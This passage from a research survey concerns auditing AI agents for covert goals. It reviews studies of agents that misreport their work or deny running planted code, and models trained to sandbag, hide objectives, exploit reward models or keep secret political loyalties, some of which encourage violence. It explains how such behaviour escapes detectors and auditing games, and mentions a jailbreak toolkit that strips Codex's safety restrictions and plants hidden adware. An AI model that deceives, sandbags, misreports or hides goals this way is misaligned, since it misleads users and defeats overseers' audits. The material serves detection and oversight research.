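A mismatch is evidence that the two agents differ in some way, which could be the model, the prompt, the temperature, the retrieved documents or the surrounding software. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings could make their test reject a service that was still running the right model, and they note that the cause cannot be determined from outputs alone. Many changes are routine, such as a model upgrade or a corrected opening time in the prompt. An auditor who finds a mismatch should therefore expect a harmless explanation unless she has other evidence, especially if she watches many agents and some alarms are due to chance.

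She can narrow down the cause by checking which requests account for the difference. The statistic in Wang and colleagues' test is a sum with one term for each task, so the largest terms show where behaviour changed most. She can break down differences in text replies the same way. If an agent's answers have shifted on every subject, the most likely cause is a new model or a new tone. If they have shifted only for customers with complaints, she has a reason to read those answers closely.

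A match means only that the test found no difference on the requests the auditor used, given the number of replies she had. For example, a bot's conversations about baggage could all match even if the deployer had since added an instruction about refunds.

### Small additions to long prompts

None of the studies tested whether these tests can detect one covert sentence in a prompt of several hundred words, which is what an auditor would most like to know. Wang and colleagues added short messages to a model that had none. White and colleagues varied prompts that were only about five sentences long. Chen and colleagues added a single sentence to an existing prompt, but it was an instruction about tone, which can affect every reply.

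A covert sentence may slightly alter replies on unrelated subjects, as the single space did for three of the five small models. A very sensitive test might detect that change, but it would also detect a corrected opening time, and the auditor couldn't tell the two apart. A less sensitive test would miss the correction and probably the covert sentence as well.

The sentence's effect could also show in the replies it is meant to change. Those replies would be better evidence, but a passive auditor may not see any if the instruction concerns only a few customers, such as locked-out users.

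Passive auditors also have to deal with customers making different requests. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's replies with the statistics of its normal output to detect instructions that an attacker has slipped into its input. When requests varied realistically, the monitor wrongly flagged 92 per cent of normal replies. Comparing each reply only with normal replies to the same request reduced this to 30 per cent, but a passive auditor would rarely have such replies. Even with this improvement, the monitor caught only 60 per cent of cases in which the model followed the attacker's instruction without leaving a visible trace in its reply.

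An active auditor who suspects a particular instruction can avoid both problems by choosing requests that test for it and sending the same ones to the agent and the reference model. In the permutation test above, ten answers from each were enough because every request came from a locked-out user.

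## Recognising a covert goal in an agent's replies

An auditor who has replies to well-chosen requests still has to decide whether a covert goal shaped them. The goal might be to steer customers towards a purchase, promote a political party or avoid mentioning a remedy such as a complaint to a regulator. Such a goal changes the content of replies, so the auditor no longer has to rely on faint traces in unrelated text. But agents with no hidden goal also recommend products, take sides and leave things out.

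### A hidden advertisement in a programming agent

Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) describes a real hidden instruction with a commercial purpose. Drimel's *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (2026) reports that the security company examined Haiou, a bundle of files meant to remove the safety restrictions on OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The bundle also adds a lasting instruction to the agent's settings that makes it answer greetings with an advertisement for a gateway, a service that passes requests on to language models. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) lists "hi", "yo" and "are you there?" among the greetings, and quotes Check Point's view that the free bundle is probably a way to find customers for the paid gateway.

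The advertisement was clearly visible, but Check Point found the instruction by examining what the bundle changed. An auditor who began every conversation with a programming task might never have triggered it. Drimel warns that the same mechanism could bias recommendations or technical advice less visibly, but he reports no such case.

A biased reply does not always reflect the wishes of the company whose name is on the agent, because another company may have written the instruction behind it. Microsoft (2026) reports that companies hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one sends the user's AI assistant an instruction to remember to recommend the company first. An auditor with a new account would never see that bias, because the instruction would be stored in the memory of individual users' assistants. If a user sent the auditor a conversation that showed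 the bias, the auditor could easily blame the wrong company.

### How detectors work

A classifier trained on replies labelled as affected or unaffected by a covert goal can score new ones. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained several on AI search engines' answers, after language models had inserted advertisements into them. The best one labels each token as part of the product's name, the advertiser's name, other advertising text or ordinary text. It found 99.8 per cent of advertisements like those it had trained on, and almost 99 per cent when newer models wrote them and tried to hide the promotion. A smaller classifier, which checks whether each sentence follows naturally from the one before, fell from 93.8 to 62.7 per cent on the hardest of these tests.

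Inserted advertisements are easier to find than most covert goals. Even when the prompt told the model to hide the promotion, it required the model to name the product. The model also added the advertisement to an answer that another system had already finished, which may have left a detectable break in the text. An agent that favours one of two options throughout its reply leaves no such break.

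The auditor asks a judge model a question about the reply, such as whether it uses the customer's situation to push one option. She doesn't have to train the model, but she has to decide what to ask.

She can instead send the same request to a reference model that has no suspicious instruction and compare the answers. This is the most direct way to find an omission. If a support bot follows an instruction like WhatsApp's and doesn't mention the regulator, its reply contains no suspicious sentence for a classifier or a judge to find.

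### Sales assistants with a hidden goal

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, combined these approaches to study assistants that advise customers. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each and put every decision to 15 models, 20 times per model, with no goal in the prompt. They kept a decision for a given model if at least 12 of its answers were clear and at least 80 per cent of the clear answers agreed. They then used the option that the model did not recommend as the deployer's goal.

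In one example, a customer who says she is very short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no goal in its prompt, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When its prompt told it to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Each model ran under five levels of instruction:

| Level | What the system prompt contains |
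|---|---|
| No goal | The company's name and a request for replies in the style of a live chat |
| Overt | Also an objective to get the customer to choose the goal option |
| Covert | The overt objective, with an order to hide it and write like a neutral, balanced adviser |
| Policy | The overt objective, described as company policy approved by management and the legal team |
| Incentive | The overt objective, with 100 points for success and an order to consider what the customer believes, wants and fears |

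"Overt" here means only that the prompt does not tell the model to hide the goal. The customer can't see the prompt at any level.

Each customer's message disclosed anxiety, a shortage of money, a lack of knowledge or having nobody to consult. A matching message said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. The experiment generated two replies in every condition, for a total of 619,600. Two judge models labelled whether each reply pushed the goal option and whether it used what the customer had disclosed as a reason or as pressure to take that option. Jiang and colleagues use the term "exploitative push" for a reply that does both.

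They then set detectors three tasks:

- Screening: find the exploitative pushes among all replies.
- Exploitation: among replies that push the goal option, separate exploitative ones from ordinary sales talk.
- Attribution: among replies that push the goal option, decide whether the agent had a goal in its prompt or made the recommendation of its own accord.

The main detectors were trained only on overt replies from the nine open models, because an auditor could produce such data herself by giving open models an obvious goal. On the exploitation task, the best classifier was right 79 per cent of the time from the reply alone and 83 per cent when it also had the customer's message. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and no judge model averaged more than 62 per cent. Telling the agent to hide its goal made little difference to detection, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.90 on covert replies.

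In attribution, classifiers that read only the reply reached an AUC of 0.949 on overt replies but 0.612 on covert ones. On covert replies from the six closed models, which they had not trained on, the AUC was 0.533, hardly better than guessing. Two human annotators were right about 64 and 80 per cent of 50 overt pushes, but only 56 and 66 per cent of 50 covert ones. Training a classifier on covert replies from the open models raised its AUC on such replies to 0.955.

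### What the labels cover

The 0.955 figure applies only to replies that both judges had labelled as pushes. The judges knew which option was the goal, but an auditor usually doesn't, so she would first have to work out which option the agent favours and find the replies that push it.

The exploitation results include customers who were not vulnerable, because a reply also counts as exploitative if the customer says that money is no issue and the agent uses this as a reason to buy the more expensive option. Among exploitative pushes by open models, the classifier missed 10 per cent when the customer had plenty of money and 29 per cent when money was tight. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because sympathy and pressure use much the same words. The overall accuracy of 83 per cent therefore overstates how well the classifier would protect the customers who most need it.

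To check the judges' labels, two people annotated 300 replies without knowing which model or instruction had produced them. They agreed on 252, and for those the judges' shared label matched theirs 96 per cent of the time. This is good support for the labels in clear cases, but an auditor would also have to decide borderline ones. The comparison leaves out the 48 replies on which the annotators disagreed, and the detection tests leave out every reply on which the judges disagreed. The judges agreed much less about exploitation (0.60) than about pushing (0.85), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

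### The cost of hiding a goal

An agent that hides its goal also pursues it less. Jiang and colleagues tested two other ways of hiding it. The table gives the results for the open models, with the AUC for attribution in the last two columns.

| Order about the goal | Replies that push the goal option | Classifier trained on overt replies | Classifier trained on the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal in the prompt | 13.9% | – | – |
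| Goal with no order to hide it | 54.1% | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Hide it, write like a caring friend | 41.6% | 0.883 | 0.995 |
| Hide it, write like a neutral adviser | 26.2% | 0.612 | 0.955 |
| Hide it, give only plain facts | 21.4% | 0.480 | 0.996 |

Models pushed the option in 13.9 per cent of replies even without a goal. The overt goal therefore added about 40 percentage points and the covert one about 12. Telling models to sound neutral thus removed about 70 per cent of the goal's effect.

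In return, the deployer becomes harder to catch. Suppose an auditor knows which option to watch, and a reference model without the goal pushes it in 13.9 per cent of replies. To keep the chance of missing the goal to 1 per cent, by the earlier rule of thumb, she needs about 13 replies at the overt rate and about 103 at the covert rate. She can still collect that many if she can question the agent herself. Comparing the agent with the reference model fails, however, if the model would have recommended the deployer's option anyway, a case that Jiang and colleagues did not test.

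Some models keep more of a goal's effect than others when the goal is covert. Gemini 3.6 Flash pushed the goal option in 88.0 per cent of replies with an overt goal, 49.4 per cent with a covert goal and 7.9 per cent with no goal, so the covert goal had about half the effect of the overt one. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed it in at most 2.1 per cent of replies under any instruction. An auditor would probably miss a hidden goal in an agent built on that model, but the goal would also do customers little harm.

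An adviser that pushes less often may not have proportionately less influence, because customers may trust an adviser that sounds neutral. The study did not measure what customers did, but Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which advisers with a hidden objective made the odds of people choosing the worse option five to eight times higher. Participants still rated those advisers as helpful.

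The results in the last column may overstate how well the classifiers detect a covert goal, because they may have learned to recognise the order about style instead. The honest examples came from agents with neither a goal nor such an order. A classifier trained on covert replies also reached an AUC of only 0.58 on overt ones, where the agent has the same goal but a different manner. Many honest companies tell their bots to sound neutral and balanced. The study includes no agents with that order and no goal, so it is unknown how many of them the classifiers would wrongly flag.

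An auditor won't know which style a deployer has chosen, but she can train a classifier on several. One trained on the overt, caring-friend and plain-facts replies reached 0.82 on the neutral-adviser replies, a style excluded from its training data. On the closed models, training on a mixture of all four goal levels raised the AUC for covert replies from 0.533 to 0.843.

### Detectors that do not know what to look for

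Jiang and colleagues' detectors were for one kind of manipulation. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) examined what happens when an auditor doesn't know which kind to expect. They describe ten categories of "hidden intention". Four concern how an agent presents its answers: strategic vagueness, unjustified authority, excessive caution and invented consensus. The other six are unsafe code, commercial manipulation, political manipulation, reinforcement of the user's existing beliefs, emotional manipulation, and disinformation or bias.

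Despite the name, these patterns of behaviour can arise without anyone intending them. When Srivastav and colleagues sent public models requests that were likely to elicit each pattern, every model produced at least one example. Grok 3, for instance, mocked a user who felt fat and had ordered a large pizza. Emotional pressure in a reply is therefore a fault, but not yet evidence that the agent was instructed to apply it.

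To measure detection, Srivastav and colleagues set up two small open models to show each manipulative pattern on chosen topics and answer normally on others. They used 4,000 requests, half of which triggered the behaviour. Trained classifiers often failed when the same pattern appeared on a new topic, because they had largely learned to recognise the topic. For several categories, the F1 score, which combines the share of manipulative replies found with the share of flagged replies that were manipulative, fell below 0.15.

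Judge models did better when their prompt described the right category. The table shows the share of manipulative replies they missed, and then the share of normal replies they wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Prompt describes the right category | Prompt describes all ten | Prompt describes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 9% / 29% | 20% / 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% | 18% / 21% | 27% / 10% |
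| o3 | 22% / 10% | 33% / 13% | 52% / 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% / 15% | – | 2% / 66% |

A judge given a named category can compare the reply with a description, but otherwise it has to separate manipulation from helpful persuasion in general, and there is no agreed boundary between the two. Without a named category, o3 let most doubtful replies pass, while Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of normal replies. Some of those flags may be correct, because a reply can contain a kind of manipulation that the experimenters had not planted, but that can't explain o3's misses. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one judge, QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained away manipulative replies as harmless.

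Giving the judge all ten descriptions helped only partly, and it raised GPT-4.1's false alarms from 19 to 29 per cent, perhaps because each description is another chance to find a match. An auditor does best to start with a specific suspicion, for example that the bot steers customers away from regulators, and ask only about that.

### Why most flagged agents may be innocent

In these tests, half of the replies were manipulative. Covert agents are probably much rarer in practice, so a flag there is weaker evidence of a covert goal. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 agents have a covert goal, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 of the 100 covert agents and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged agents would have a covert goal.

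Srivastav and colleagues give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

Precision(π) = TPR · π / [TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)]

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly covert, π is the share of all cases that are covert, TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false-alarm rate. With π at 1 per cent, improving detection hardly helps, but reducing false alarms does:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged agents that are covert |
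|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |

In Jiang and colleagues' most realistic screening test, 9.1 per cent of replies were exploitative. The best classifier found 67 per cent of them, and 65 per cent of its flags were correct, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.6 per cent. If only 1 per cent of replies were exploitative, just 16 per cent of its flags would be correct. Heineking and colleagues' best classifier wrongly flagged only about 0.2 per cent of answers without advertisements, so if 1 per cent of answers contained advertisements, about 80 per cent of its flags would be correct. Automatic detection is therefore much closer to practical use for inserted advertisements than for subtle steering.

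A flag can still be useful for deciding which agents to examine. In the first example, flagging narrows 10,000 agents to 585 and raises the chance that an agent has a covert goal from 1 to 15 per cent. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged an agent, the chance would rise to about 77 per cent, provided the two tests made their mistakes independently. Two judge models that both mistake sales talk for evidence of a covert goal would tend to flag the same honest shop's agent.

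### When pooling replies helps

An auditor can also collect many replies from each agent and count how many the detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 5 per cent of normal replies and 90 per cent of replies influenced by a covert goal, and the goal influences one in five of a covert agent's replies. The detector would then flag 22 per cent of a covert agent's replies. If 1 per cent of agents are covert, a single flagged reply has only a 4 per cent chance of coming from a covert agent.

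With 100 independent replies per agent, an investigator can accuse only those agents with at least 13 flagged replies. About 99 per cent of covert agents would reach that threshold, compared with 0.15 per cent of honest ones, so about 87 per cent of the accused agents would be guilty. Pooling replies has also worked in real experiments, such as Amram's tests with secretly hostile prompts.

The calculation assumes that the detector flags replies from all honest agents at the same rate. Suppose instead that one honest agent in 20 has a brand voice so enthusiastic that the detector flags 15 per cent of its replies. About three quarters of these agents would reach the threshold, and only about 20 per cent of all accused agents would have a covert goal. Collecting more replies would make this worse, because the enthusiastic agents would then exceed a 13 per cent threshold almost every time. To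 avoid this, the auditor has to compare each agent with honest agents that do similar work in a similar style, or with a reference model that has the same routine instructions.

Pooling replies also helps little if the goal rarely affects them. If it affects one reply in 500, the detector flags 5.17 per cent of a covert agent's replies, compared with 5 per cent of an honest one's. By the rule of thumb, she would need about 150,000 replies to tell the two agents apart, unless she can choose requests that trigger the goal.

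### Actions missing from the final reply

Many agents also take actions such as sending emails, changing files or placing orders. The user normally sees a final reply that summarises the work, while a log records each action. A covert goal could affect the actions themselves. An agent instructed to favour one supplier might search only that supplier's catalogue and then truthfully report that it has found a suitable part.

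An omission from the summary is weak evidence of concealment because agents leave out most of their actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions. On average, a report referred to only 9.4 per cent of the actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, found that an agent can mention an action in one final reply and omit the same action from another.

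Reports can also be false without any hidden instruction to deceive. In the tests in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of those runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes agents that ran planted code. In most of their final reports, the agents did not mention the problem. In some of the reports that did mention it, they denied that the code had run, although independent logs had recorded it running.

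An output-only auditor therefore can't infer a covert goal from a false report, or clear an agent because its reports look honest. Without the logs, she can check the reports only against results the user can see, such as the files the agent changed or the order it placed. In the supplier example, the order would show which supplier the agent chose, but not that it had never looked at the others.

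## What auditors found in games with planted goals

Auditors of real agents seldom learn whether they were right. Outsiders suspected that a changed prompt was behind Grok's remarks on South Africa, but they got confirmation only because xAI gave it. Nobody outside WhatsApp knows what the company's notes did to its support bot's replies. In an auditing game, a red team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and a blue team looks for it without knowing what it is. Because the organisers know what, if anything, was planted, they can count how often auditors find the behaviour, miss it or report one in a model that has none.

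### One hidden objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send requests to the model and did not find the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly about its aims never worked under realistic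 conditions.

One team's failure is weak evidence about output-only audits, since the team may have failed for other reasons. People can also play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later studies therefore mostly use language models as auditors, since a model can play hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts.

### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it:

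- A word-game model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- A gender model gives advice that suits a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.
- A coded-instruction model receives an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but won't decode or reveal it.

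Only the coded-instruction model has its secret in the prompt, where a deployer's instruction would normally be.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from a single exchange. Replies to ordinary requests could reveal the secret, and hints in the word game were bound to. When someone demanded the secret outright, the models mostly refused, and their refusals revealed nothing about it.

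The most successful method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, on the theory that secrecy training mainly affects the assistant's role. With these methods, the auditor found the gender and coded-instruction models' secrets more than 90 per cent of the time. Both methods worked poorly on the word-game model, whose training had strongly suppressed the English word, but asking for the word in another language helped.

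Tools that read the model's activations also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. If a model refuses a question without using its secret, its activations may hold no trace of the secret. These tools looked much better on the word-game model in an earlier draft, but Cywiński and colleagues found that the narrow training data had biased the model's activations towards the secret. They corrected this by mixing in ordinary chat data. A planted secret can therefore be easier to find in a model's activations than one that arose naturally.

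Researchers call prefilling a black-box method because it uses only text. But a customer in a chat window can write only her own messages, so she can't use it. Cywiński and colleagues also told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, which made its task much easier.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* tested auditors that had no such hint. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, which Prasanna and colleagues later tried to expose by questioning student models. Each copy learned its behaviour from either conversations that displayed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the copies not to confess, using either examples of discreet answers alone or a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Combining the behaviours with the training methods produced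 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talked to a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

| What the auditor could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and set the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
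| Also have the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Also write the start of the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Also amplify honesty in the model's activations | 22.3% |

The helper is a second model that writes many varied inputs and runs them all. Without it, the auditor often left its tools unused. In two thirds of the runs where the auditor had a tool for making the audited model continue raw text, it never used that tool. Amplifying honesty hurt the audits because the models then reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

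How the red team had trained the model affected the auditor's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but 22.2 per cent of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On the latter models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

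Plain chat was enough to reveal behaviours that appear in many ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion, and it revealed concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It rarely revealed behaviours that appear only under a specific condition, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the auditor had the model with this behaviour write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then tested how the model treated employees of different companies, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The user messages a model writes may therefore reveal what triggers a behaviour, but most deployed agents don't let customers see them.

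These success rates overstate what an outside audit would achieve. Even the auditor with plain chat could set the system prompt, which a deployer's customer can't. Allowing ten guesses also made success easier, and because every model in *AuditBench* has a planted goal, there was no penalty for guessing wrong. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses the same auditor but gives credit only if the auditor's report names the exact preference, such as one for Fanta.

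### Innocent models that looked guilty

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the blue team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they performed below their real ability on tests. Two of the models were sandbagging, and the other three were not. The red team had also given some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

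The blue team had 160 person-hours. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and varying prompts, and gave little weight to its classifiers based on model activations. It judged one of the five models correctly. It accused all three innocent models of sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two models that were sandbagging.

Cedar escaped detection because the red team had trained it to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. When it miscounted musical instruments in a test question, its mistake closely resembled one the weaker model made. The blue team had done better in a trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort to disguise its models. Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate an error rate, but the game shows that suspicion based on odd-looking text can be badly misleading.

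### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger examined how much an auditor needs to know before starting. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to a politician they call A. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help A, the models encourage the user, even towards violence. With other users, they act as ordinary assistants.

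The training set had 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the model displayed the loyalty, and in others it refused to help a user who supported A without extreme views, or an extremist who supported a different politician. A penalty during training kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

The resulting loyalty was narrow. It appeared in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met the condition, but in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user was not extreme enough and at most 1 per cent of conversations about another politician. When Lamerton and Roger left out the refusals, the 7-billion-parameter version also encouraged supporters of other politicians, mostly ones politically similar to A, in 19 per cent of conversations.

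They then tried five methods with prompts written in advance:

- asking the model about its loyalty;
- writing the start of its reply;
- writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad;
- having it continue raw text;
- having it write both sides of a conversation.

Each method used ten prompts three times, which gave 150 answers across all methods for each model at each level of knowledge. The table shows how many answers revealed or displayed the loyalty.

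| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both the condition and the name | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

None of the 150 answers succeeded, so the true success rate is probably below 2 per cent. Knowing the condition but not the name didn't help. The loyalty also stayed hidden at the first three levels when Petri improvised whole conversations instead of using fixed prompts.

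A persistent auditor could learn more than the low rates at level 4 suggest. When she asked the 7-billion model directly and named the politician, five of 30 answers revealed the loyalty. At that rate, 17 questions would give her a 95 per cent chance of at least one such answer. But she might not recognise it, because models under this kind of questioning often invent secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger counted only answers that gave the right politician, condition and behaviour. They first used a judge model to flag such answers, and although it had a full description of the loyalty, they found on inspection that a third of the flagged answers were false alarms. An auditor who knew only the name would have no description to check against.

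At level 5, Petri played angry supporters of A and drew out the loyalty in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of such conversations before any loyalty training, apparently because it complied with extreme requests. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the tests on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. With fixed prompts, 18 per cent of answers revealed loyalty to A, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for the other politicians.

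An auditor who applied this comparison to a list of 100 politicians and 50 possible conditions would have 5,000 combinations to test, which would take 100,000 conversations at 20 per combination. Random requests would be no better, since she would need about 3/*p* of them to meet a condition that occurs with probability *p*, and few users ask for help with political violence.

### Why a measurable difference did not expose the loyalty

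Loyalty training also slightly changed the models' behaviour on ordinary requests. Lamerton and Roger measured this on WildChat conversations, where the token probabilities of the 7-billion model diverged from the original's by an average of 0.0043 nats per token. Because KL divergence adds up over successive tokens, a reply of 400 tokens would provide

0.0043 × 400 ≈ 1.7 nats

By the earlier rule of thumb, a tester who accepts a 1 per cent chance of missing the loyal model needs

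ln(1/0.01) / 1.7 ≈ 2.7

or about three replies. The stricter calculation, which also limits false alarms to 5 per cent, gives about five. None of the replies would have to concern politics.

This tester knows both distributions exactly and can run the likelihood-ratio test. The auditors in the experiment instead looked for a confession or the behaviour itself, neither of which appears in small shifts in the probabilities of ordinary words.

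An outside auditor also couldn't easily run the ideal test. If the original model is open, she can calculate its probabilities, but she can't get the agent's probabilities if it returns only text. She could still test whether the agent's replies fit the original model with a method like Gao and colleagues', which can detect fine-tuning even from unrelated replies. A positive result would mean that someone had fine-tuned the model, but many honest products are fine-tuned too.

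Adding up the divergence token by token gives the evidence in a whole reply only if the original model wrote the text. Lamerton and Roger measured the figure of 0.0043 nats on existing replies from another chatbot, so the divergence on Qwen's own replies could be higher or lower. Their training penalty also applied to this kind of text, and the models may differ more on other kinds.

The figure also includes harmless effects of fine-tuning. Training on sixty thousand conversations written by other language models can change a model's style and make it more likely to refuse political requests. A control model trained only on the refusals would probably diverge from the original too. An auditor looking for a loyalty needs to know how far the loyal model diverges from such a control, which Lamerton and Roger did not measure.

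Their other results show that overall divergence is a poor guide to how easily auditors can detect the loyalty. They trained three more models on data in which ordinary chat diluted the loyalty examples. These models diverged from the original by 0.021 to 0.024 nats per token, about five times as much as the earlier model, so by the formula a single reply would be enough. But when auditors who knew the politician's name questioned them, at most 0.7 per cent of answers revealed the loyalty, compared with 3.3 per cent for the earlier model.

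### Questioning compared with internal access

When a prompt sets an agent's goal, an insider can find it by reading the prompt, but this is harder when the agent's input also includes long documents, tool results and instructions that someone else has slipped in. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the instructions an agent had been given, using the activations behind its reply. In one test, each of 250 prompts gave the open model Qwen3.5 9B an ordinary role, a covert goal and orders to conceal it. PRISM's list included the covert goal 84 per cent of the time.

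GPT-5.5, which saw only the reply, named the covert goal 56 per cent of the time. This is a high rate for a single reply, but Gressel and colleagues had kept only prompts whose covert goal the agent followed. An auditor can't select replies this way, and most replies from a deployed agent may not involve the goal. GPT-5.5 also lost points for length, which suggests its lists were too long, so the covert goal may have been one guess among many.

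Some of what PRISM recovered was also present in the reply. Gressel and colleagues kept the reply fixed and recomputed its activations while blocking access to the prompt. PRISM then recovered 33 per cent of all instructions in the covert-goal prompts, down from 65 per cent. The reply itself therefore seems to have carried about half of the recoverable information. This split is only approximate, because PRISM was not trained on activations computed with the prompt blocked.

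When a model's goal comes from training, there is no prompt stating it for an auditor to read. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The training data was 152,980 conversations, about half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They then asked eight models with trained-in goals whether they had a particular goal. A model that has the goal can give the same denial as one that doesn't, so the text alone couldn't show which denials were false. The probes separated true denials from false ones with an AUC of 0.90 or more for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

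A much simpler measure did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and to denying a lie. The median AUC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. An outsider might therefore get much of the probe's benefit without access to activations if the agent's provider returns token probabilities.

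These results are compatible with *AuditBench*, where access to activations helped little, because the probes only tested for a goal already named in the question, while the *AuditBench* auditor had to work out what the hidden behaviour was. Lamerton and Roger's auditors likewise made no progress until they had a name to ask about.

Auditors with internal access still have to meet the activation condition. One of the eight models steered questions about graphics processors towards a fictional cloud company, but only if its system prompt described the user as a business customer. Under that prompt, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials with 2 per cent false alarms. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense had no hidden goal under the free-customer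 prompt.

Someone who can retrain a model can make it more willing to confess, which is an alternative to reading its activations. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly on purpose, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave it goals in its system prompt and told it to keep them secret. One goal was to book only American Airlines flights, even when these cost far more.

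When questioned after the task, the retrained model admitted to a hidden goal almost every time it had one, and falsely admitted to one at most 1 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one and revealed none of its details. The retrained model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, and in three of the four tasks it revealed as much even when the prompt supplied a harmless decoy goal to confess instead.

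An outside auditor can't retrain someone else's agent. Li and colleagues also tried leaving the agent as it was and questioning a retrained copy about the finished conversation. This worked less well, but still far better than questioning the original. But the copy must be given the conversation with the hidden prompt included, so an outsider would need the deployer's logs.

Models also differ in how well they keep a secret given in their prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40 per cent of the details without retraining, and all of them when Li and colleagues wrote the start of its reply, a method called prefilling. When the prompt also contained a decoy, prefilling recovered 40 to 48 per cent less in three of the four tasks, and Claude mentioned the decoy almost every time.

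### Trained-in goals as stand-ins for prompted ones

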